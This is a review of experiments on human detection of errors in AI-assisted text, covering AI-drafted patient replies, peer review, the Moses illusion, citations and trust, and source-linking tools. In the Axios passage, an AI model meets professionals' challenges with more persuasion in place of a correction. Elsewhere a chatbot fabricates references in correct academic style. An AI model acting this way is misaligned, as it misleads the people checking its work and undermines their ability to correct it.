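The closest test with AI drafts is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, lists the serious errors that four of the drafts contained. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, information about stomach viruses.

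*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians from PcMED Project, reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and 15 missed the one involving ketoacidosis. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

Of the 20 physicians, 35% to 45%, or at most nine, sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the text but left the error in. An organisation that treats edits as a sign that staff have reviewed a draft would have counted those physicians as careful.

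Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one patient a reply with a serious error in it. These ratings were not unreasonable for the set as a whole, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but no one could have told from them that serious errors had got through.

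Biro and colleagues suggest that the correct drafts made the physicians less watchful. They also mention automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which other experiments have tested more directly. Their study can't isolate this bias because every physician worked from AI drafts, with no comparison group that edited a colleague's drafts or wrote replies from scratch. Such a group might have missed things too.

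The messages in this experiment were a few sentences long, had no reference list and got one reader before being sent, while a published report or paper usually gets several readers and more time. Most of the errors were also within a physician's own expertise, and the physician could read the patient's symptoms, but a reviewer who faces a false reference has neither advantage. The detection rate of about one third is close to the BMJ's, but the tasks are so different that this may be a coincidence.

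The study also does not show how many errors reach patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI drafts they were offered. Fewer errors get through than in the simulation if they tend to discard the bad drafts, but more might if they use drafts mainly when they are too busy to write.

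### Planted errors and real ones

Researchers who plant errors also decide how hard the errors are to find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, shows that this choice can greatly affect the result. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models found the first set so easily that it was useless as a test, so Litvak wrote subtler errors, often by deleting a sentence that a reader would need. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors in the final set, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how closely such errors resemble those in real papers. The same objection applies to the BMJ's 29%, since different errors would have given a different figure.

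Real errors can be harder to find than planted ones. The NHS news summary *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Each discrepancy was a pair of statements that couldn't both be true, so a careful reader could have found it without opening any source. The comparison with the BMJ is loose because these were journal readers, approached in person by researchers, who looked only at tables and figures.

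Five per cent of 39 discrepancies is about two per reader, and the BMJ's reviewers found between two and three of nine errors. The percentages are far apart, but the number of errors each person reported is nearly the same. If people tend to report two or three problems however many there are, the detection rate depends on how many errors the document contains, and a rate from one document can't be applied to another with many more or far fewer. The evidence for this is thin, since the readers, tasks and errors all differed, but it fits Greenhalgh's account of listing three flaws and stopping.

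People who search for a single kind of error do better. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports for discrepancies, typically spending 23 minutes on each report, and a senior scientist then went over the results. They agreed on 479 discrepancies. On average, each of the three had found 46% of these. This overstates their detection rate because the total leaves out any discrepancy that all four missed.

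Their results also show that real errors vary widely in how hard they are to spot. Of the discrepancies, 299 were noticed by only one of the three scientists, 78 by two, and 69 by all three. If the scientists had worked independently and every discrepancy had been equally easy to spot, the first two numbers would imply that all three noticed about seven at most, not 69, even if one scientist was much better than the others. Some discrepancies were obvious to everyone and many were very hard to spot, as Tierney had argued about misprints. A set of planted errors that is mostly obvious or mostly subtle will therefore give a misleading average detection rate.

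Knowing about the experiment could also change how reviewers behave. Schroter and colleagues thought reviewers might take less care over a paper that wasn't going to be published, or more care because someone was scoring them. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that the test papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed the papers must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with the papers and looked harder.

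Low detection rates are unlikely to be just a product of artificial conditions. In one earlier trial, a group of reviewers didn't know they were in a study. The trial's 221 reviewers commented on an average of two of the test paper's weaknesses, with no significant differences between the groups. The journals' reviewers in the COBPeer study also didn't know that anyone would score their reports, and they caught only a fifth of the incomplete items.

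### Fabricated references

The BMJ planted methodological errors, and Biro planted medical ones. As of December 2026, it appears that no one has published an experiment that planted fabricated references in a manuscript and measured what share of them human reviewers caught.

The BMJ's figure of 29% can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch false references. A reviewer can recognise biased randomisation from a description of the method, but a well-made false reference shows no sign of being false. This suggests that reviewers who only read the document would catch fewer than 29% of false references. Those who look up every title could catch far more, so an average over all reviewers would depend mostly on how many of them look anything up.

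In the *GhostCite* survey, which 30 reviewers answered, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. The sample is small, and reviewers' descriptions of their habits are weaker evidence than a count of the errors they find. Some of them may never have received a paper with a fake reference.

*ScientistCrew* (2026) reports a related experiment on software, a set of AI agents that write and check papers. The developers altered some citations in a manuscript so that they pointed to the wrong paper, and widened some claims beyond their evidence. One altered sentence, about a type of loss function (the formula that a model learns to minimise), cited a real paper on a different technique. The agent that audits citations flagged every altered citation in three separate runs, with no false alarms, and could describe what the cited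 paper did. The developers were testing their own tool on errors they had made themselves. The same manuscript would also suit a test of human reviewers, with half working as they normally do and the other half required to open each cited paper.

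## Experiments on why readers trust polished prose and references

Reviewers in the planted-error studies, including the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, missed many errors within their own expertise. One reason psychologists have studied is that people read for meaning and pass over a wrong word if it fits. People may also judge text more likely to be true when it is easy to read, and they trust a statement more when it has a reference, even if they never look at the reference.

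### Wrong words that fit the context

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, and four were. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), participants gave the usual answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions despite having the knowledge to see the problem. When the same material was presented as true-or-false statements, with Moses at the start of the sentence, they missed 26.5%. Either the new format or the position of the name could explain the improvement. A reader judging a statement has to assess the sentence itself instead of looking for an answer.

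The illusion depends on the wrong word resembling the right one, and it disappeared when Nixon replaced Moses. The surrounding topic matters too. In an experiment listed in Büttner's (2002) table of two decades of such research in *Moses and the Ark*, Barton and Sanford asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash. In one version of the question, 80% noticed the problem when the crash involved a bicycle, but only 26% did when it involved a plane, because burial is a more natural subject after a plane crash.

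Readers are more likely to miss a wrong name when it resembles the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes questions like the one about Louis Armstrong's famous line on first setting foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, even though they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. In Büttner's table, participants caught 91% of unrelated names, 70% of names related in meaning, and only 51% of names that resembled the right one in both meaning and sound. A reference that attaches a well-known surname to the wrong paper is a similar partial match.

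According to an article called *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that readers check a sentence in two stages. They first compare it roughly with what they know, and inspect the wording only if they notice a mismatch. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, so "Moses" passes the first stage and readers don't inspect it. The typical words a language model uses to fill gaps are likely to pass too. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes a revised account in which readers have both a correct and an incorrect intuition, and their answer depends on how the two interact.

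Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, cite an experiment that timed people as they read each word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it. This means inattention to the word does not explain the misses, so telling reviewers to read every word would not be enough.

### Knowledge, money and careful reading

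Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people fall for the Moses illusion because they don't know the facts. They gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions online, half of them distorted. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Afterwards they asked participants directly for each fact, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Participants had given the usual answer to 54% of the distorted questions. Excluding questions about facts they didn't know lowered the figure only to 52%.

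Reviewing the facts beforehand doesn't help much either. In earlier experiments by Reder and Kusbit, participants studied the relevant facts just before the questions. They answered faster and knew more of the answers, but caught no more of the distortions.

Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark", with the key word capitalized only some of the time. The students then missed 24% of the distorted questions after seeing capitals and 29% after seeing none, but they also rejected slightly more of the sound questions after seeing capitals. Kamas and colleagues used signal-detection analysis to measure the students' ability to tell good questions from bad ones separately from their readiness to call any question bad. The students' ability had not measurably changed, and the differences in their answers reflected how willing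 they were to object. A reviewer who has just heard about a scandal over AI errors may likewise query more references without getting better at picking out the false ones.

Other kinds of emphasis helped somewhat. In a later experiment by the same group, included in Büttner's table, participants missed 30% of the distortions when an extra question beforehand stressed how the wrong name differed from the right one, compared with 42% when the extra question was irrelevant. In one experiment, putting the wrong word in capitals also made participants better at detecting errors, though part of the change was again a greater willingness to object. These results suggest that showing reviewers what to compare helps more than giving them a general reminder of the facts.

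Speckmann and Unkelbach also tested whether paying people for accuracy helps, in a laboratory experiment with 315 students. One group gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. This group fell for 40% of the distorted questions, compared with 48% in the group with no money at stake. The reduction followed the trend the researchers had predicted, but the total number of correct answers did not rise significantly. Instructions may reduce these errors more than money does. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people missed 18% of distortions when told to put accuracy first and 33% when told to balance accuracy with speed.

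Experts are less likely to overlook errors about their own field, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary of *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017). *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people were better at catching distortions when there were more of them. Half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were distorted, while a reviewer may read dozens of sound references for each false one, so in that respect errors were easier to catch in the experiment than in ordinary review.

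The illusion can explain why people miss errors that contradict what they know. Everyone who fell for the question about Moses had the right answer in memory, and so does a reviewer when a draft misstates the result of a trial they know well or credits a familiar finding to the wrong group. But the experiments are a limited guide to reviewing, because a fabricated reference often contradicts nothing the reader knows, and even a reader who was immune to the illusion could miss it.

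### Text that is easy to read

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a text its processing fluency. In the usual experiment on its effects, people tend to rate a trivia statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. A common explanation is that the statement is easier to read the second time. If so, a well-written draft would gain some credibility from its style alone.

Some evidence suggests that people miss more errors when text is easier to process. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a 2008 study by Song and Schwarz in which people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the questions were harder to process. They interpret the difficulty as a cue that makes readers more critical. They also cite a 2015 study by Lee, Kim and Schwarz in which a fishy smell had a similar effect. That result is surprising enough that other laboratories would need to repeat it before anyone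 relied on it. The finding on difficult text is more useful here, though it concerns only single trivia questions.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) found something similar in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*. They watched 16 doctoral students and postdocs use a chatbot of their choice for a task from their own research, and awkward language was one of the things that made participants check its answers. One went back to a paper because the chatbot's summary "doesn't use the language the authors used". Another found an answer so wordy and empty that they gave up on it and searched Google. This suggests that smoother answers would have given them less reason to check. However, two participants were more likely to check when the chatbot made a bold statement.

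A study at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, and that phrases expressing uncertainty helped them judge accuracy better. This can only work if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and if the hedges stay in the text. An editor preparing a draft for publication may well cut them.

Mistranslation shows why style is a poor guide to accuracy. Someone who reads only the English version of a translated text can notice clumsy sentences but can't tell whether a smooth one matches the original. Someone who reads a fluent summary of a scientific paper without opening the paper has the same problem.

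The evidence that fluent prose makes reviewers miss more errors in documents is weaker than the evidence for the Moses illusion. The evidence on fluency comes from short statements, laboratory questions and what a few people said as they worked. A direct test would put the same errors into rough and polished versions of one report and compare how often reviewers catch them.

### References that nobody opens

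The best experiment on whether references affect readers' trust comes from *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025). In March 2024 the researchers recruited 303 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences.

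The researchers randomly assigned participants to see answers with no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when participants moved the mouse over it. For some participants, the addresses were the top results of a Google search on the answer. For others, the researchers picked addresses at random from searches on earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about sales software.

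Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones, but still more than answers with none. Participants rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over one in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 moved the mouse over one at least once.

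Ding and colleagues counted this mouse movement as a check, though it revealed only the page's address, not its contents. The share of answers that participants compared with a source was therefore probably below 9.8%. When participants had looked at a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation. The difference was not statistically significant, so a random citation seems to have stopped raising trust once participants looked at it.

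Participants who checked also tended to report lower trust. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that sceptical people monitor more. But checking may also have made people sceptical, especially if the address had nothing to do with their question. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so this result is only a correlation.

Ding and colleagues' comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,000 ratings as separate observations, although each person supplied ten, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The valid citations came from a search done after GPT-4 had written its answer, so some of those pages may not have supported it either. The experiment shows that references raise trust, but because it planted no errors, it doesn't measure how many mistakes people accept as a result.

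Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed one researcher who watched a list of references appear and said "I like the look of that". Another, who had encountered "phantom references" before, distrusted the chatbot's references. Several participants found that sources with relevant titles did not support what the chatbot had implied, but they learned this only by opening them.

People who open sources usually benefit. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answering questions with ChatGPT's help checked sources 30 times, and in 4 of those cases their final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong one. One participant became more confident after verifying an answer through its sources, but less confident on another task where some links did not open or led to irrelevant pages. References should affect readers' confidence in this way, but they can do so only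 if readers open them.

Surveys suggest that people check much more often. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying what AI tells them. Ding's volunteers were different people doing a different task, so the gap between 91.6% and 9.8% does not measure how far people's behavior falls short of what they say. The students also reported less progress in judging whether an answer was accurate, and one who consulted authoritative sources said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

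### Warnings

One simple remedy is to warn people about AI errors. The Scientific American article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

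Some students said they already trusted AI at mathematics. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate a deadline at work. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough". Scientific American gives neither the number of students nor the rates of checking, so it is unclear how large an effect the successful warning had. The students may also have checked more without finding more errors.

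A longer lesson did no better in Estonia. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not lower that rate.

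Warning people about AI-generated information may not stop it from misleading them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Participants read a misleading article written by AI, and it influenced their reasoning whether they believed a person or a machine had written it. A warning beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the misinformation reduced its influence, and combining a warning with a correction eliminated it, but a correction is possible only after someone has found the error.

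Nine of the 16 researchers in Visani Scozzi's study said they did not trust language models. Yet six participants reported an inaccuracy and accepted it without checking further, sometimes because it did not matter for their purpose. Six put off verification until they came to use the information in their own work. Waiting can be a sensible way to save time, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues point out that the later check may never happen.

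One of these researchers suspected that a quotation was invented, looked it up in the paper and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. This satisfied the researcher, who did not check the next two quotations. Participants also tended to accept, without checking, summaries of papers they had never read, but checked selectively when they knew the paper.

These observations come from 16 people who knew they were being observed but not that the study was about verification. The researchers could record only decisions that participants voiced or acted on, and people often decide not to check without saying or doing anything that shows it. The study is therefore better evidence of why people skip checks than of how often they do.

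Scientific American also reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School gave participants feedback after each item and cash for correct answers. These measures reduced deference to faulty AI but did not end it. Money had a similarly limited effect on the Moses illusion, so lack of effort can explain only some of the errors that people miss.

### When a good reference was hard to fake

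Before language models, a full and correctly formatted bibliography was fair evidence that its author had spent time with the literature, even for a reader who opened none of the sources. Inventing a reference meant thinking up a plausible title, suitable authors, a journal and page numbers, and risking exposure by anyone who knew the field, so it was often easier to find a real paper.

The argument can be put in figures. Let r be the share of authors who have consulted the literature, u the chance that such an author supplies a well-formed reference, and v the chance that an author who has not consulted it does so. The probability that the author of a well-formed reference has done the reading is then

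ru / (ru + (1 − r)v)

Suppose that 80% of authors have done the reading, and that 95% of them supply a well-formed reference, compared with only 2% of those who haven't. A reader who sees a well-formed reference can then be 99.5% sure that its author did the reading. If language models raise that 2% to 95%, the probability falls to 80%, which is what the reader would have assumed before seeing the reference, so the format is no longer evidence that the author did the reading.

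These numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends only on u and v becoming equal. Part of the older habit still works, because fabricated references are still rare in scientific papers and a reviewer who assumes that a given reference exists will nearly always be right. But the reviewer can no longer tell from a reference's appearance whether it is false. Clumsy formatting may even mislead, since a hurried author can mangle a genuine reference while a model formats a false one perfectly.

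A well-formed reference was always weaker evidence that the source supported the claim than that the source existed. Long before AI made drafting easy, an author could cite a real paper they had misread or never read. The effort of inventing a source protected readers against fabricated references much more than against unsupported claims.

Reviewers could respond by looking for signals that still take effort to produce. A model can invent exact page numbers and quoted passages, so these help mainly by making the source quick to check. Readers gain assurance only when someone has checked the source and would be held responsible for a mistake.

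### Professional reviewers

Most of these experiments tested students or paid volunteers on questions that did not matter to them. A referee or a law partner knows the subject, has a reputation to protect and can ask the author for an explanation. Cantor and Marsh's result suggests that knowing the subject reduces the number of errors people miss because they are reading for meaning. This knowledge should help most with wrong figures and misdescribed findings in the reviewer's own speciality, and least with references to papers the reviewer has never heard of.

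Professionals also have habits that make them miss errors. Visani Scozzi's participants were trained to evaluate sources, but they often put off a check after weighing its effort against its likely benefit. Reviewers with a deadline make the same calculation over a much longer document. They also see few errors, and in the laboratory, distortions were harder to catch when errors were rare. Automation bias adds to the problem in experiments where people check data that AI has extracted from documents.

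Experienced people can also choose a poor way to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in an AI model's output. The model responded with more persuasion instead of a correction. One of Visani Scozzi's researchers asked a chatbot three times for sources in a field where little had been written, and received fabricated references in correct academic style. Both exchanges could feel like verification, though neither involved opening an independent source.

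Ding's 9.8% is the figure least likely to apply to referees. His volunteers asked about whatever they liked, often knew roughly what the answer should be, and lost nothing if it was wrong. Referees may look up a much larger share of references, or a smaller one because a paper can have a hundred of them and the volunteers saw at most five at a time. The effect of a reference on trust is more likely to hold for professionals, because scholarly training teaches people to treat a cited claim as better supported than an uncited one.

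## Experiments in which people check AI output against its source

Most of Ding's volunteers never looked at the references under an answer, so we can learn little from them about how well people check an answer against an open source. Several research teams have studied this by giving people AI output and its source and asking whether the two agree. Participants typically catch 60% to 80% of errors that are plain from the source. BMJ reviewers found only 29% of the errors in the first paper they reviewed, but refereeing a clinical trial is much harder than comparing one statement with one source. Participants catch far fewer errors when they are given an AI explanation instead of the source, or when they have to apply a rule as well as find a number.

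### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three ways of helping people check AI output. They recruited 162 members of the American public to judge details that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, participants marked five answers as correct or incorrect, making 15 in total. The answers covered the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

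The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones as well. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong. In one article, about a large grouse called the capercaillie, leaving out carrion for predators had reduced raids on the bird's nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer was a 70% drop in predator sightings.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of 54. One group had the full article as a PDF, which they could scroll and search. Another had the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as closest in wording to the answer. The last group had a short explanation from a language model that the researchers had told to justify the answer. This group's instructions, however, said that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. For some wrong answers, the model instead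 explained why the answer was incorrect, and the researchers left those explanations in.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (derived) | Correct answers rejected (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% | 2% |

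The times cover only the answers that people judged correctly. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

The last two columns are estimates worked out from the accuracy and acceptance figures. Let d be the detection rate and c the share of correct answers that people accept. If 30% of the answers are wrong, then

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − d)

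Subtracting one from the other removes c and leaves 0.3(2d − 1), so

d = ((accuracy − acceptance)/0.3 + 1)/2

For the explanation group, accuracy minus acceptance is 0.808 − 0.865, or −0.057. Dividing by 0.3, the average share of wrong answers, gives 2d − 1 = −0.19, so the detection rate d is about 41%. The actual share may have differed from that average, but a share of 25% or 35% would change each of the three detection rates by at most about six points.

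Irons and colleagues also analysed the wrong answers separately, and their results are consistent with the derived order. The explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than the article group (by 1.18 standard deviations) and the passage group (by 1.78).

Overall accuracy hides this gap because it counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Out of every 100 answers, the explanation group let through about 18 wrong ones and rejected 1 correct one. The article group let through 8 and rejected 6. These mistakes have very different consequences in a document headed for publication, since a false alarm leads to a second look while a missed error gets published.

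Accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 2% of the answers were wrong and each group behaved as before, the explanation group would judge 97% of answers correctly and the article group 91%. The explanation group would seem better at checking, even though it would still miss most of the errors.

### Why explanations did worse than passages

Irons and colleagues explain the gap using a distinction from research on automation. Software that gathers information usually helps people, but software that also recommends a decision tends to make them worse at noticing its mistakes. The passages only provided information, whereas the explanations usually came with a verdict.

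The explanation group trusted the AI's answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the article group and 4.3 for the passage group. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, and they were as confident in their own judgements as the other groups were. This automation bias is a problem for anyone designing a review, because the AI that was supposed to serve as the check made people less watchful.

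The researchers separated simple answers, such as the study's location, from answers that combined material from several parts of the article, such as a list of threats. On simple answers, the kind of help people received made no measurable difference to their accuracy. On combined answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance.

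An answer that lists three threats may draw on three separate paragraphs, and the search may return only one of them. A reader who can't find a threat in the passages doesn't know whether the answer is wrong or the search missed the right paragraph. The passage group accepted fewer of the combined answers than the article group, which suggests that people often rejected an answer when they couldn't tell. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people given passages also worked faster than people given the full text, but missed more of the relevant information.

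The 41% figure should not be applied directly to professional review, because the participants had no stake in the data and a specialist might be less willing to accept a machine's explanation. The explanations came from GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, and might be more useful from a stronger model asked to look for faults. However, the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting material, so the results describe people who did look at it.

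The share of errors was also far higher than in most real documents. At a 2% error rate, about nine in ten of the passage group's rejections would be false alarms. People might also catch fewer errors if they encountered them less often, as happened with distorted questions in research on the Moses illusion.

### Explanations with the evidence one click away

People in the CSIRO explanation group could not open the article. As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the experiment directly, but *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations alongside the evidence. Its 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a percentage for the AI's certainty, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose either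 to use the verdict or to do more research.

Almost everyone opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. They suggest that one reason for the difference is that the documents in their own study opened in the same window as the claim.

Participants still used the wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the correct ones. The rate for wrong verdicts was 39% among people who saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% among those who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% among those who saw neither. These differences were not statistically significant. An explanation may therefore do much less harm when it accompanies the evidence than when it replaces it. The comparison with CSIRO is loose, because participants who chose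 to do more research may only have been unsure and not have found the error.

Explanations reduced checking. Among people who saw none, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% in the two groups that saw explanations. Some participants seem to have used the explanation as a summary and skipped the documents. Others found mistakes by comparing the explanation with the documents, including one who said that reading explanations helped them "spot errors in the AI's logic". People who trusted the AI more tended to rely less on the evidence, but the correlation was modest.

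*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites attempts to correct this, such as having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. These attempts reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. Capital letters had a similar effect on students in Kamas's experiment on the Moses illusion.

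### How the checking task is set up

An organisation can also change what it asks checkers to do when they find an error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 US online workers in *Bias in the Loop*, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in April 2026. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

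The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the participant. The researchers scored only the other seven, of which four were wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to type in the right value.

People who had to type a correction objected less often than those who only had to mark the error. They missed more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, but this small advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. Requiring a correction can still be worse when a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

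Half the participants could win £0.75 on top of their £1.95 fee if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. A larger bonus with better odds might have worked, though the researchers think people may already have been doing their best. People who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching errors in the next seven tables than people who had seen three correct ones.

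Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were keen on AI. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. An organisation that has AI enthusiasts check AI output may still be choosing weaker checkers.

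The kind of error made the largest difference:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Participants could always see the source table and the rules on screen, including that a figure must cover the whole company and be an absolute amount. Nearly one in five still missed a number that didn't match the table, and more than two thirds missed errors that required them to apply a rule. Only 21% recognised that a figure from a BlackBerry table was correct, which required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

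These results suggest that people who can see the evidence on the screen catch most wrong figures but not most misinterpretations. An unsupported claim in a research report often resembles the rule-breaking figures, because the source contains the same words and numbers but with a different meaning. A checker who doesn't know the field may find the passage, see the matching number and approve the claim.

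People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their judgement was right or wrong, so a manager who timed them would have learned little about which checks had worked.

Like the test of physicians with AI-drafted messages, the study had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much of this was automation bias.

### Links to the exact passage

ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM attach citations to individual statements, and readers can click through to the source. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that these citations do not show which statements are most likely to be wrong, and that readers still have to decide whether the source supports each statement. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes several more precise designs. One, Traceable Texts, links phrases in an AI summary to the corresponding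 phrases in the source. Another, attribution gradients, splits each statement into separate claims and links each claim to evidence.

Precise links to the source can save time without helping people catch more errors. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had a model write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. Wherever a number belonged, the model wrote the name of a table field, and a program filled in the value. Readers could hover over a number to see where it came from. More than 99% of these links pointed to the right field, compared with less than half when a program searched the table for a matching value.

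The researchers then gave 60 people four reports each, two with links and two without. In some reports, they had replaced one number with another from the table that differed from it by no more than two. People caught these errors equally often with and without links, but with links they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident.

In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and highlights the text or part of an image behind each answer. Each of 92 students checked eight answers, four with highlights and four without. Across the study, half the answers were wrong. Highlights raised the share of wrong answers that students caught from 60% to 70%, and the share of correct answers they accepted from 71% to 86%.

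The students confirmed correct answers in 71 seconds with highlights and 82 seconds without. They spent about 76 seconds on wrong answers either way. A reader only has to find the match to confirm a correct answer, but may have to search the rest of the page before rejecting an answer that the highlighted text doesn't support.

The difference between the two studies may come from how hard the evidence was to find. The basketball statistics were all in one table, so people could find any number eventually, and links mainly shortened the search. The students had three minutes to search long pages, maps and timetables. Without highlights, they correctly judged 53% of the answers about single pages, barely better than guessing. Highlights raised this to 62%.

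The system that chooses the links can also pick the wrong evidence. Nguyen and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of human annotators and found that 70% of the evidence it picked was right for questions about single pages, and 47% for tasks with several steps. In the basketball reports, the links were almost always right, but Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the words around a linked number could still be false. For example, a report might link correctly to a player's 30 points but describe a comeback that never happened.

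In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested software that compared each quotation in a chatbot's answer with the source documents. It underlined close matches in green, partial matches in yellow and weak matches in red. Clicking on a quotation opened the source at the relevant passage. The 26 participants were professionals, including journalists, filmmakers and game writers, who also used a version with only numbered citations.

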